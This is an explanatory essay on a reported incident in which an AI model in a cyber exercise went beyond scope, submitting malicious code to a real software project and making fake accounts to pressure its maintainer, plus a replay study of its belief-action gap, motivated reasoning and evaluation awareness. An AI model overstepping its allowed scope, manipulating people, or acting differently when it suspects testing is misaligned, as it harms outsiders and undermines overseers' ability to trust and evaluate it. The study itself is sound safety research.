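In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake during an AISI cybersecurity exercise. It had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to someone's software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model called the people it was targeting "personas" and said they were simulated. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

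In October, AISI published a replay of the incident that tested whether this false belief explained the attack. If the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, it should stop once it had good evidence that the maintainer was real.

When the context window fills up during a long task, the software replaces the earlier work with a summary, and the model continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues used this to change the evidence available to the model. They took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The model then either continued the task, while another AI system simulated the responses of websites and tools,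 or answered questions about its target.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed.

To check whether the model was ignoring the summary while it worked, the researchers added a section telling it not to attack. The model then continued in only 3 of 25 runs, so the summary could change its behavior, even though the information that its target was a real person did not. This control serves the same purpose as the visible marks in the mirror test, which rule out the possibility that an animal is simply indifferent to marks.

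Anyone relying on the model's answers would have expected it to stop, which is a good reason to test models through their choices as well.

However, asking whether an attack would harm someone draws attention to harm, which models often hadn't considered when they attacked. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57% of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The model may have formed the belief only when asked, in which case its answers don't show what it believed while it was working.

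The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they said it would. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its bad arguments always favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about the maintainer, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a planted character, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026. The date is one of the simplest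 facts about a model's circumstances, and GPT-5 made a similar mistake when it believed that GPT-5 had not yet been released.

The replay has a weakness that the original incident did not, because its maintainer really was simulated. A model that recognised this could attack without believing that it would hurt anyone. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison for this reason. In a separate set of 100 simulated exercises, it correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in less than 10%, so recognising the simulation is less likely to explain its behaviour.

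Those 100 exercises also show how evaluation awareness can make progress hard to measure. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, and when asked, it identified the exercise as an alignment evaluation 45% of the time. The newer models were much more suspicious, so they may behave better in general, or only when they think someone is testing them.

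Researchers could separate these explanations by changing how strongly the models suspect they are being tested while keeping the exercise the same. Experiments of this kind have already given some evidence that suspicion affects behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, described them in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced it.

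cheema complains that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how large this effect is. Anthropic could estimate it by running the same exercises with and without steering against suspicion. It would also need runs with equally strong steering in a random direction, because steering can disrupt a model in ways that have nothing to do with what it believes.
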